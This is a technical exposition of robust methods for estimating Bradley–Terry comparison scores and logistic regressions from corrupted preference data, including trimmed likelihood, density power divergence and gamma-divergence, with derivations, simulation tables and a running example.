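Suppose an item wins 90 of 100 games against one opponent, with no recording errors. The maximum-likelihood score gap is log(90/10) = 2.20. Leaving out the five worst games removes five losses, and the gap grows to log(90/5) = 2.89. Leaving out ten removes all the losses, and the gap becomes infinite. In general, if the favourite's true winning probability is p and trimming removes a share a of the games, all of them upsets, the fitted gap is

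log(p / (1 − p − a)),

which is too wide for every a above zero and infinite once a reaches 1 − p.

The same thing can happen in a larger set of comparisons. If some ranking of the items disagrees with at most K results, trimming can remove those results. Spreading the scores ever further apart in the order of the ranking then brings the trimmed loss towards zero, but no finite scores make it zero. In a league where the favourite wins 95% of games, trimming 5% can remove practically every result that keeps the scores finite, even though a robust method should cope with losing a few per cent of the data.

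Čížek (2006) concluded in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models* that ordinary trimmed likelihood in binary regression fails to identify the true parameters at any trimmed share between 0 and 1, even with unlimited clean data. Without trimming, the pulls of a favourite's wins and losses cancel on average at the true scores. If trimming removes the losses of a favourite with winning probability p but keeps its wins, an expected pull of p(1 − p) remains. For Bradley–Terry scores, this pull always widens the gap between favourite and underdog, so the errors cannot cancel across pairings. Multiplying all the true scores by a number slightly above 1 lowers the trimmed loss.

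Čížek also says that trimming causes separation, where, in logistic regression, some combination of the features divides the two outcomes perfectly. For Bradley–Terry scores, separation means that Ford's condition for finite scores fails.

In the running example without any flips, leaving out 15 games moves the score with the lowest trimmed loss from −0.01 to +0.37. Trimming data that has no flips therefore distorts the score nearly as much as fifteen flips distorted the maximum likelihood estimate.

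This is why some encouraging experiments provide little evidence about Bradley–Terry scores. Xu and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items that all followed a fixed order, then reversed a random share of the results. They tested an adaptive version of the algorithm, which estimates how many comparisons to leave out. With 1,000 comparisons and 10% reversed, 99.3% of the comparisons it removed were errors, and it removed 99.4% of the errors. With 30% reversed, both figures were about 94%. At 50% reversed, where the data carry no information about the order, about half of the removed comparisons were errors.

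In these simulations the lower-scored item never won by chance, so every result against the true order was an error. The adaptive rule relies on this, because it increases the number of comparisons it removes until that number matches the number that contradict the fitted order. Once every upset is removed, minimizing squared error on results of ±1 still gives finite scores, but maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood does not.

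*Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* includes an example that uses logistic regression to distinguish real images of handwritten zeros and ones. Flipping an adversarially chosen 1% of the training labels cut test accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. Trimming 5% of the data gave every corrupted example a weight of zero and raised accuracy to 98.4%. Removing five times as many examples as necessary did little harm to accuracy here, but accuracy depends only on which outcome has the higher fitted probability. It could stay high even if the fitted probabilities had become too extreme, which is the error that matters for scores.

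### Trimming whole pairings

Trimming is safer when it removes upsets together with the favourite's wins. Čížek notes one case in which ordinary trimming does not fail, and credits it to Andreas Christmann (1994). In this case the data have large strata, meaning that the number of observations at each feature vector grows with the sample. In Bradley–Terry data, such a stratum is a pairing that many judges have compared. One can treat the pairing's whole record as a single observation and trim the records that fit the scores worst. A favourite's 90–10 record then fits a true probability of 0.9 perfectly, so trimming does not single out its ten losses.

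One can compare records of different sizes and probabilities by measuring how much worse the common scores fit each record than its own observed share of wins does. The running example has only two records, and leaving out either one makes the other fit perfectly, so the estimate could be 0 or −1.61. Suppose the item also plays 100 games against an opponent of known score 1 and wins 27. This record and the even one both give a score of almost exactly 0, so the algorithm can now identify the record against the weak opponent as the outlier. Trimming whole pairings suits a corrupted batch or a campaign aimed at one pairing. It does little against careless annotation spread over all pairings, because then no record is clean.

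For data in which most pairings occur only once or twice, Čížek proposed symmetric trimming. For each comparison, compute

r = min(log p, log(1 − p)),

where p is the fitted probability that the first-listed item wins, and leave out the comparisons with the lowest r. The rule looks at the less probable result whether or not it happened. A favourite's wins and losses therefore leave together, and the expected pull at the true scores stays at zero. In terms of the weight function w(q), symmetric trimming gives weight 1 to pairings below some degree of lopsidedness and weight 0 to the rest. This satisfies the condition w(q) = w(1 − q) from the previous section.

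Čížek proved that the estimator converges to the true parameters as the amount of independent, clean data grows. The proof requires a condition that rules out rival solutions and a smooth distribution of r with positive density around the cut-off. A comparison dataset with a fixed set of pairings violates the second requirement, because all games between the same two items share one value of r. If the cut-off falls on that value, the rule doesn't determine which of those games to remove. A workable version drops every game in which the favourite's fitted probability exceeds a chosen limit, then fits the scores to the rest by the usual method of matching each item's wins to its expected wins. Minimising the remaining loss under such a limit would be a mistake, because it could reduce the loss simply by making more games lopsided enough to drop.

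With a limit of 0.9, this version removes all 100 games against the weak opponent in the running example and gives a score of exactly 0. It discards 85 correct results to remove 15 wrong ones, and its efficiency on clean data is 0.85. If the flips are in the evenly matched games, it gives −0.62, which is worse than maximum likelihood, because it keeps only the corrupted pairing. Symmetric trimming can also disconnect the comparison graph. An item that has faced only much weaker opponents loses all its games and cannot be scored.

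Čížek's simulations show how much this kind of trimming can reduce precision. He fitted a logistic regression with two normally distributed features to 100 observations, 500 times per setting, and left out 25 of them each time. In the contaminated samples, he moved 5% of the points by a moderate or a large distance in both features and gave them the less probable outcome for their new position. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients.

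| Estimator | Clean data | Moderate outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.26 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Bianco–Yohai | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.33 |
| Bianco–Yohai with feature weights | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Symmetric trimming | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Maximum likelihood reweighted after symmetric trimming | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Contamination hardly changed the error of symmetric trimming, but that error was already so large that maximum likelihood had a smaller one even with moderate outliers. Čížek therefore recommends symmetric trimming only as a first step. The fit in the last row weights each observation by min(0.1, p, 1 − p), where p is the outcome probability estimated by the trimmed fit. The weight is constant until the probability of the less likely outcome falls below 10%, then shrinks gradually. This weighted fit was the only method in the table that did well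 in all three settings.

The distant outliers in this experiment have no counterpart in plain Bradley–Terry data. In the running example, the same reweighting after a first fit of 0 gives −0.27, close to the Bianco–Yohai estimate. The gradual weights restore part of the flipped record that symmetric trimming had removed.

### A guarantee for corrupted labels

*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the error of the alternating algorithm. The result covers several regression models, including binomial regression, in which each data point records the number of wins y in m trials with winning probability σ(βᵀx). A single comparison is a data point with m = 1, and m comparisons of the same pair form one data point.

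An adversary may inspect all n data points and replace the outcomes of a share ε of them. With d parameters and at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² data points, the algorithm's output satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖β̂ − β‖ = O(ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε) / m)).

For single comparisons this becomes O(ε log(1/ε)). The theorem assumes that

- the feature vectors are independent draws with mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, which means that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution,
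- the length of β is below a known constant R, and
- ε is small enough.

The algorithm also keeps the length of its own estimate below R, so trimming cannot produce infinite coefficients. It stops when another round would improve the average loss by less than ε²/m. The printed algorithm leaves out a fraction 2ε of the data in total, although the accompanying text gives ε.

The proof shows that the algorithm stops only where the average pull towards the true β is small, and that every such point is close to β, so the algorithm doesn't have to find the best possible subset. The remaining clean data pull the estimate towards β, more strongly the further it is from β. The remaining corrupted data cannot pull very hard the other way, because they must fit at least as well as the clean data that the algorithm left out. Otherwise, swapping them would lower the loss. Awasthi and colleagues report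 that earlier analyses of trimming for linear regression gave an error on the order of the noise level σ, which doesn't shrink as the corruption rate falls.

This result is compatible with Čížek's. He showed that trimming doesn't recover the true parameters exactly, even with unlimited data, and Awasthi and colleagues' bound also stays above zero as n grows. Under their assumptions, trimming a small share ε of clean data causes a bias of at most the same order as their bound.

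For single comparisons, however, the theorem doesn't show that trimming is better than maximum likelihood. Changing one outcome changes the total pull by x or −x, whatever the scores are. Under the same assumptions, corrupting a share ε of the outcomes shifts the average pull by at most the order of ε√log(1/ε), while the curvature of the log loss stays above a positive constant. Untrimmed maximum likelihood therefore has an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is slightly smaller than the bound for trimming. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also reports that maximum likelihood estimates Bradley–Terry scores accurately when a small number of comparisons are arbitrarily corrupted. These bounds omit constant factors, and the running example shows that trimming can still remove most of the error in a particular dataset.

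The theorem supports trimming more strongly when each data point is a long record. If the adversary replaces whole records of m comparisons, the same argument still gives ε√log(1/ε) for maximum likelihood, but the bound for trimming shrinks roughly as 1/√m. This is another reason to trim pairings where the data allow it.

Comparison data meet some of the theorem's conditions. Every x has the same length, and listing the two items in random order gives x mean zero. The condition on β holds if typical score gaps are moderate. The assumption of independent draws is more doubtful, since tournaments follow a schedule and some platforms choose each match based on earlier results.

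The sub-Gaussian condition is harder to meet when there are many items. The theorem first rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance. With 200 items and random pairings, the rescaled value along the direction that isolates one item is close to zero in 99% of comparisons and about 10 in size in the other 1%. A normal variable with the same variance would almost never reach 10, so the bound's constant must grow with the number of items. This growth reflects a real limit, because an adversary who controls 1% of the comparisons can replace one item's entire record, and no estimator could then recover that item's score from the results.

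The required sample can also be large. For 100 items and a corruption rate of 1%, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is about a million comparisons, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

The label-corruption theorem covers an adversary who can change results but not choose who plays whom. Ballot stuffing does both by adding votes on selected pairings. Awasthi and colleagues obtain the same error rate for this harder problem by first filtering out unusual feature vectors, but the filter requires the covariance of the clean ones. For comparisons, this means knowing how often each pairing would have occurred without the attack.

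Later work removes other restrictions, but not the ones that matter most for Bradley–Terry data. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, call Awasthi and colleagues' rate optimal. Their own method runs in nearly linear time and handles heavy-tailed noise and a wider class of models, but its error is larger, of order √ε. It also requires normally distributed features and noise with the same variance at every feature vector, whereas a comparison's result has variance p(1 − p), which depends on the pairing.

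*Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (2023) drops the assumptions about the features, which could suit irregular comparison graphs, but it assumes oblivious corruption, meaning errors that don't depend on the data. This assumption fails if an attacker flips the results of close contests or a careless annotator makes most mistakes on difficult pairs.

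## Density power divergence

The density power divergence gradually lowers a pairing's weight as the pairing becomes more lopsided, whereas symmetric trimming drops the pairing once it becomes too lopsided. One parameter, α, controls how fast the weight falls. At α = 0 the method is maximum likelihood, and at α = 1 it is least squares on the probabilities. No published study appears to apply the divergence to plain Bradley–Terry scores, so the formulas for comparisons below come from its theory for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

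### From a divergence to a loss

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones introduced the density power divergence in 1998. For a data distribution g and a model distribution f, it is

d_α(g, f) = Σ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) f^α g + (1/α) g^(1+α)], with α > 0,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and becomes an integral for continuous data. As α goes to 0, this tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising that is maximum likelihood. Hölder-DPO, a training loss for language models covered later, uses a version of the same divergence.

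The last term doesn't involve the model, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The middle term contains an average of f^α over the data distribution, which we can replace with an average over the observations. *Robust and Efficient Estimation in Ordinal Response Models* (Pyne, Roy and colleagues, 2022) points out that, unlike many other divergences, this one doesn't require a separate smooth estimate of g.

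Differentiating the objective gives estimating equations in which each observation's maximum-likelihood contribution is multiplied by f^α. The estimator is robust because this gives less weight to observations that are improbable under the model. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) call this downweighting in *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference*. The first term of the divergence subtracts the expected value of the downweighted contribution, which removes the bias as Cantoni and Ronchetti's correction does.

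Comparisons don't all share one distribution, because each pairing has its own probabilities. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, deal with this by computing a separate divergence for each observation and averaging the results, a method they had developed a year earlier. Each comparison is then a sample of one, and g puts all its probability on the result that occurred. If that result has fitted probability q, the divergence is

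q^(1+α) + (1 − q)^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) q^α + 1/α.

The constant 1/α doesn't affect the scores, but it makes the loss equal 0 at q = 1 and tend to −log q as α goes to 0. The loss never exceeds 1 + 1/α, so at α = 0.5 even the most improbable upset adds at most 3 to the total, whereas the log loss has no upper limit.

### Why the first two terms are necessary

The term −(1 + 1/α) q^α falls as q rises, so minimising it favours scores that make the observed results more probable. Minimising this term alone with α below 1 gives overconfident scores. If i beats j with true probability p, the term's expected value is lowest when the fitted odds are (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1−α)). Every fitted score gap is therefore 1/(1 − α) times the true gap. At α = 0.5 the gaps double, and a favourite that wins 90% of the time gets a fitted win probability of 98.8%.

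The sum q^(1+α) + (1 − q)^(1+α) corrects this. It is smallest at q = 0.5 and grows as q approaches 0 or 1, regardless of who won, so it penalises overconfidence. With both terms, the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability.

Both q^(1+α) and (1 − q)^(1+α) are generally needed. At α = 0.5, dropping the first again doubles every gap, while dropping the second shrinks every gap to two thirds of its true size. The exception is α = 1, where (1 − q)² is redundant because q² − 2q already equals the squared error (1 − q)² minus 1.

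### The weight of a comparison

The fitted probability changes with the margin m at the rate q(1 − q). The derivatives of the three terms with respect to m are therefore

- (1 + α) q^(1+α) (1 − q) for the first,
- −(1 + α) q (1 − q)^(1+α) for the second, and
- −(1 + α) q^α (1 − q) for the third.

The first and third add up to −(1 + α) q^α (1 − q)². Adding the second, reversing the sign and dropping the constant factor 1 + α gives

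pull = (1 − q) [q^α (1 − q) + q (1 − q)^α].

The log-loss pull is 1 − q, so the weight function is

w(q) = q^α (1 − q) + q (1 − q)^α.

Ghosh and Basu's estimating equation for logistic regression contains the same weight in different notation. The weight is the same at q and 1 − q, as Fisher consistency requires. At α = 0 it equals (1 − q) + q = 1, which gives maximum likelihood. At α = 1 it equals 2q(1 − q), and the loss, including its constant, is 2(1 − q)².

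Chi and Scott (2018), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, derive the α = 1 case differently. They start from the squared distance between the true and fitted probabilities, estimate it from the data, and show that minimising the estimate is equivalent to fitting the probabilities to the 0–1 outcomes by ordinary least squares.

| α | w at q = 0.5 | w at q = 0.9 | w at q = 0.99 |
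|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the scores, so only the ratios within a row matter. At α = 0.5, a game in a 99–1 pairing has about 15% of the weight of an even game, and at α = 1 it has about 4%.

When a favourite with a large lead M loses, q is close to e^(−M) and the weight is roughly proportional to e^(−αM). Each further point of lead then multiplies the upset's pull by about e^(−α), which is 0.90 at α = 0.1, 0.61 at α = 0.5 and 0.37 at α = 1. The next table gives the pull of an upset, rescaled so that a result in an even game always has a pull of 0.5.

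| Favourite's lead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

For every α above zero, the pull of an upset first rises with the lead and then falls. Mild upsets still have more pull than results in even games, and at α = 0.1 so does an upset against a lead of 5.

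The pull of an upset fades to zero as the margin grows, so the estimator redescends. This does not contradict Kobayashi (2025), who proves in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* that only the gamma-divergence redescends within a family that also includes the density power divergence. His theorem concerns an observation that moves off to infinity while the model stays fixed, as a measurement can. Under the density power divergence, the observation's down-weighted contribution then vanishes, but the correction that the estimator subtracts stays the same, so some influence remains. A comparison has only two possible results, so an upset becomes more extreme only when the pairing becomes more lopsided, and the correction for that pairing then shrinks to zero too.

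### The running example

In the running example, the item has 50 recorded wins in 100 games against the equal opponent and 80 in 100 against the weak one. Its estimated score solves

w(p₁)(50 − 100p₁) + w(p₂)(80 − 100p₂) = 0,

where p₁ = σ(θ) and p₂ = σ(θ + 3). Maximum likelihood gives −0.51. The estimate is −0.44 at α = 0.1, −0.35 at α = 0.25, −0.23 at α = 0.5 and −0.12 at α = 1.

At α = 1, the fit predicts 47.0 wins in the even games and 94.7 in the lopsided ones. An even game has about five times the weight of a lopsided one, so a surplus of 3.0 wins in the even games balances a deficit of 14.7 in the lopsided ones. Most of the discrepancy therefore remains in the games that contain the flips. The Cantoni–Ronchetti estimate of −0.19 lies between the results for α = 0.5 and α = 1, as expected from its relative weight for the lopsided games, which also lies between theirs.

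These weights still don't help when the flipped results are in even games. With all fifteen flips there, the records are 35 and 95 wins, and the estimates are −0.55 at α = 0.5 and −0.57 at α = 1, both slightly worse than maximum likelihood. A larger α also reduces precision on clean data, so it isn't automatically better.

These results treat each game as one observation. One could instead treat the item's whole record against an opponent as a single binomial outcome. This makes no difference at α = 0, but for α above zero the weight f^α depends on the probability of the whole record. At a score of 0, the probability of exactly 80 wins in 100 games against the weak opponent is about 4 in 100 million, so this record would have almost no influence.

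With only two records, however, the method can discount the clean record instead of the corrupted one. At α = 0.5, the binomial version has a local minimum near 0 and a lower one near −1.61, the score that fits the corrupted record alone. Adding the clean record used earlier, 27 wins in 100 games against an opponent of score 1, makes the minimum near 0 the lower of the two. Like trimming whole pairings, this approach suits a corrupted batch of results if enough clean records agree with one another.

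### Influence functions for generalised linear models

Ghosh and Basu study generalised linear models, a class that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. They treat the explanatory variables as fixed, so contamination can change the results but not the schedule of comparisons, which fits the case of flipped results.

Suppose only one of n comparisons is contaminated. Rewritten in terms of margins, their influence function for logistic regression is

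IF = (1/n) Ψ⁻¹ x (1 − q) w(q), with Ψ = (1/n) Σ p(1 − p) w(p) x xᵀ,

where q is the fitted probability of the contaminating result and x has its 1 on the winner. The sum runs over all comparisons, and p is the fitted probability that the first-listed item wins. When every comparison is contaminated at once, the separate effects add up.

The weight in this formula reduces the effect of an upset through w(q), but through Ψ it also reduces the information from every lopsided pairing. In the electrical picture, each comparison is now a wire of conductance p(1 − p)w(p), so down-weighting a pairing raises the resistance around it. For an item that has played only opponents three points below it, the two effects cancel exactly, and one flipped result moves its score as far at α = 1 as under maximum likelihood. The fading pull in the table protects an item only if it has also played opponents closer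 to its own score.

Ghosh and Basu conclude that the influence function is bounded for most generalised linear models when α is positive. They also state that it is unbounded for maximum likelihood in every such model. This is true of Poisson regression, where a wrongly recorded count can be arbitrarily large, but not of logistic regression with fixed explanatory variables, where maximum likelihood already has a bounded influence function. For comparisons, the benefit of a positive α is that it reduces the influence of improbable results.

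The paper also shows that, under regularity conditions, the estimating equations have a sequence of solutions that converges to the true parameters as the sample grows, with approximately normal errors. The result doesn't guarantee that every solution converges to them, and because the loss isn't convex for any α above zero, a fitting program may stop at a different solution.

Their efficiency tables for logistic regression give 71% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 1 when the coefficients are very close to zero, but the variance formula in the same paper gives 100% at every α. Each outcome then has probability close to 1/2, so all observations have nearly the same weight, and a common weight cancels out of the variance. The tabulated figures match the weight itself, 2^(−α), which suggests that the calculation behind the tables omitted this cancellation.

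### Extreme features in logistic regression

Leverage also affects reward models. In the earlier one-feature example, a flipped pair with a feature gap of 10 distorted the maximum-likelihood coefficient about fourteen times as much as one with a gap of 1. With the density power divergence, the feature gap still multiplies a flipped pair's pull on the coefficient, but the pair's weight falls exponentially as the margin grows.

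| α | Pull × gap, for a gap of 1 | Pull × gap, for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.0009 |

At α = 0.1, the distant pair still does more than five times as much damage as the near pair, but at α = 0.5 and above it does less.

Chi and Scott found the same effect in simulations at α = 1. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 200 binary outcomes and four features. The coefficients were 1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the feature vectors came from two overlapping groups centred at 0.25 and −0.25 in every feature. To each dataset they added a single outlier with outcome 0 and the same value δ for all four features, and varied δ from −0.25 to 24. At δ = 3, the true model already gives outcome 0 a probability of about one in a million.

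As the outlier moved away, the maximum-likelihood coefficients shrank towards zero. The least-squares estimates hardly changed, though they varied more from dataset to dataset wherever the outlier was placed. A second experiment fixed the outliers at δ = 3 and increased their number from 0 to 20, with similar results. Chi and Scott call the shrinkage implosion, and in a reward model it would make the predicted preferences too close to 50%.

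Their third experiment tested whether the method could pick out the relevant features. Each of ten datasets had 500 observations and 500 features, and 50 of the features affected the outcome. In each dataset, 100 observations were outliers that had outcome 0 even though their high values of the relevant features should have made outcome 1 almost certain. All the methods used the elastic net, a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

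| Method | Relevant features found (of 50) | Irrelevant features selected (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9.3 | 101.5 |
| Huberised support vector machine | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Least squares on probabilities | 48.0 | 0.5 |

The Huberised support vector machine is a classifier whose loss is linear for badly misclassified points, which caps their influence much as Huber's loss does. The cap was not enough for these outliers, because each still had the full capped influence, multiplied by its large feature values. Least squares on probabilities gave them almost no influence.

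All of these outliers lay in directions where the true model makes confident predictions, which is the easiest case for this method. The weight depends on the fitted probability, not on the length of the feature vector. With Chi and Scott's coefficients, a point with features (100, −200, 0, 0) has a predicted probability of exactly 0.5. It keeps full weight however far its features are scaled up, so its influence is unbounded. In a reward model, such a point would be a pair of answers that differ greatly in several respects whose effects on the reward cancel. Limiting the influence of such pairs still requires separate feature weights.

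The robust and maximum-likelihood fits were almost the same on two real datasets, one of spinal measurements for 310 patients and one of 8,701 genetic markers for 1,152 lung cancer patients and 1,136 controls. Chi and Scott therefore recommend running the robust method alongside maximum likelihood and examining the data if the two disagree.

### Ties and graded preferences

Some comparisons allow ties, or grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". Pyne and colleagues cover this case with an ordinal model, which adds random noise to a hidden score and reports the category that the total falls into. For comparisons, the hidden score is θᵢ − θⱼ. With logistic noise and a tie whenever the total lies between −c and c,

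P(i wins) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ − c) and P(j wins) = σ(θⱼ − θᵢ − c),

and a tie has the remaining probability. At c = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The loss keeps its form, with the first two terms replaced by a sum over all possible results:

Σ_k p_k^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) p_observed^α.

Pyne and colleagues show that the estimator remains Fisher-consistent. With more than two possible results, however, consistency no longer requires all results of a pairing to have the same weight. For example, with c = 0.5, a favourite with a lead of 3 has probabilities of 92.4%, 4.7% and 2.9% of winning, drawing and losing. Under maximum likelihood, a loss lowers its score with a pull of 0.97 and a draw with 0.89. At α = 1, the pulls are 0.090 for the loss and 0.104 for the draw. The draw now counts for more because it is less improbable. This kind of estimator can therefore treat a surprising result differently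 from a very surprising one within the same pairing, which isn't possible with only wins and losses.

The paper's simulations corrupt the features instead of the recorded categories, so they are more relevant to reward models trained on graded preferences than to annotators who choose the wrong grade. In one design, each of 1,000 samples had 200 observations, five categories and one feature with a true coefficient of 1.5, and 20% of the feature values were wrongly recorded as 25. With logistic noise, the average estimate was 0.01 under maximum likelihood, 0.01 at α = 0.1 and 1.21 at α = 0.6. On clean data, all three averages were between 1.51 and 1.53.

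A small α did much better in a design with three features, three categories and 20% of the feature vectors replaced by (25, 25, 25). The true first coefficient was 2.5, and its average estimate rose from 0.12 under maximum likelihood to 1.77 at α = 0.1 and 2.60 at α = 0.3. In another design, the errors set only the first feature to 5, again in 20% of observations, and the fitted model included two irrelevant features. The estimate at α = 0.3 was then only 0.71. The α needed to remove most of the bias thus depended heavily on the kind of error, even at the same contamination rate.

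Pyne and colleagues also predicted quality grades for wines from 11 measurements, fitting the model to 75% of the data and testing it on the rest. With logistic noise, accuracy was 51.9% for maximum likelihood, 52.1% at α = 0.1 and 53.1% at α = 1. These differences are small for a single split of the data, and nobody knows how many of the grades were wrong.

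## Gamma-divergence and heavy contamination

Suppose a tenth of the results come from outside the model and have almost no probability under it. The remaining results then contribute 0.9 times the model's distribution to the distribution of the data. An estimator unaffected by this constant factor can still recover the true scores. The gamma-divergence gives such an estimator, while the density power divergence is sensitive to the factor.

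Jones, Hjort and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators*, found that the two estimators performed quite similarly. They also noted that the newer one was equivalent to an estimator Windham had proposed in 1995. Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008), in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination*, showed that the newer estimator's bias can be very small even when much of the data is contaminated. No published study appears to apply either divergence to plain Bradley–Terry scores, so the formulas below adapt results from logistic regression.

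### From the divergence to a pull

Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, write the divergence between a data distribution g and a model distribution f as

D_γ(g, f) = [‖g‖ − Σ (f/‖f‖)^γ g] / (γ(γ + 1)), where ‖f‖ = (Σ f^(1+γ))^(1/(1+γ)) and γ > 0.

The sums run over the possible outcomes. As γ goes to 0, the estimator approaches the maximum likelihood estimator. In *Minimum Gamma Divergence for Regression and Classification Problems*, Eguchi (2024) uses Hölder's inequality to prove that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Multiplying g by a constant multiplies the divergence by that constant, so the best-fitting f stays the same.

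The normalising term ‖f‖ prevents the overconfidence that maximising f^γ alone would cause. The density power divergence subtracts a correction, whereas the gamma-divergence divides by ‖f‖^γ, which is larger for lopsided pairings. For a comparison whose result has fitted probability q, the part that depends on the scores is

−q^γ / (q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)).

Since q/(1 − q) = e^m, this simplifies to

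−σ((1 + γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)).

Write s for σ((1 + γ)m). Differentiating with respect to m, reversing the sign and dropping a constant factor γ gives

pull = s^(γ/(1+γ)) (1 − s).

In a pairing with fitted probabilities of 90% and 10%, γ = 1 gives s = 0.988 for the favourite. Its wins then have a pull of 0.0121 and its losses a pull of 0.1091. The ratio is one to nine, so the pulls cancel when the favourite wins 90% of the time. Dividing by 1 − q gives the weight function

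w(q) = [q(1 − q)]^γ / (q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ))^((1+2γ)/(1+γ)),

which is again the same at q and 1 − q.

Hung and colleagues call s^(γ/(1+γ)) the weight and say that it reduces only the influence of results that disagree with the model, unlike methods that discount every lopsided case. However, they multiply this weight by 1 − s instead of the usual 1 − q, and 1 − s is much smaller for a favourite's win. In the 90–10 pairing, the pulls of wins and losses are both 12% of their maximum-likelihood values, so the gamma estimator also discounts the whole pairing.

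A flip changes the total pull by w(q), so the weights also measure how much a flip matters in each kind of pairing. The table lists the weights relative to the weight of an even pairing.

| Estimator | 60–40 | 90–10 | 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Density power, α = 1 or 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
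| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| Gamma, γ = 2 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The two families are close when α and γ are 0.5, which fits the finding of Jones and colleagues, but they differ more above 1. With only two outcomes, the density power weight is 2q(1 − q) at α = 1 and q(1 − q) at α = 2. These weights differ only by a constant factor, so both settings give the same scores. However large α is, each further point of lead eventually multiplies the weight by at least about e^(−1), or 0.37. For the gamma-divergence, the factor is about e^(−γ), which keeps shrinking as γ increases.

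In the running example, the gamma estimate is −0.19 at γ = 0.5 and −0.05 at γ = 1, compared with −0.51 under maximum likelihood and a true score of 0. A density power fit with α = 0.62 also gives −0.19, but no α brings the estimate closer to 0 than about −0.10.

For reward models, the gamma-divergence handles leverage much as the density power divergence does. For a flipped pair with a feature gap of 10 and a margin of −10, the product of pull and gap is 0.07 at γ = 0.5, compared with 10 under maximum likelihood. Eguchi proves that the product of pull and margin stays bounded for every positive γ. Pairs whose large feature differences cancel in the reward still need separate feature weights, which Hung and colleagues suggest adding for extreme features.

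### Why heavy contamination can leave little bias

Consider one pairing in which a share c of the results follows the true distribution f₀ and the rest follows some other distribution h. The data distribution g enters the sum in D_γ linearly, so the divergence splits into

D_γ(g, f) = c·D_γ(f₀, f) − B(f)/(γ(γ + 1)) + a constant,

where B(f) = (1 − c) Σ (f/‖f‖)^γ h.

Hung and colleagues print the B term with a plus sign, but their definition gives a minus. The sign does not affect their argument that B is negligible if the model gives the bad results almost no probability. Minimising the divergence to the contaminated data is then nearly the same as minimising c times the divergence to the clean model. The factor c makes the curve shallower but does not move its minimum. Fujisawa and Eguchi express this as a Pythagorean relation, in which the divergence from g to f is approximately the divergence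 from g to f₀ plus the divergence from f₀ to f.

For the density power divergence, the corresponding approximation is D_α(c·f₀, f). Probabilities that sum to 1 cannot match c·f₀, which sums to c, so the minimum generally moves away from f₀. *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (Kanamori and Fujisawa, 2013) extends the model to estimate the contamination rate along with the parameters.

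The split does not require 1 − c to be small. This is an advantage over the influence function, which approximates the bias only at low contamination rates, as Nakagawa and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences*. The argument does require the bad results to be improbable under the model, however many there are.

### Normalising each comparison or the whole sample

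Real comparison data may have many errors in some pairings and none in others. *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression* (Kawashima and Fujisawa, 2018) shows that in such cases it matters where the normalising term is applied.

The formulas above normalise each comparison separately. Summing the split over all pairings again gives the clean divergence, with each pairing weighted in proportion to its clean results. If B is negligible, the estimator behaves as if the bad results were not in the schedule, and the true scores still minimise the clean part.

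The alternative uses one normalising term for the whole sample and minimises

−(1/γ) log A + (1/(1 + γ)) log N,

where A is the average of q^γ over all comparisons and N is the average of q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ). Differentiating this gives the density power estimating equation with its bias correction multiplied by A/N. On clean data the ratio is close to 1. If every pairing has the same share of improbable errors, the ratio falls to about the clean share and adjusts the correction by the right amount. If the shares differ, one ratio cannot suit all the pairings.

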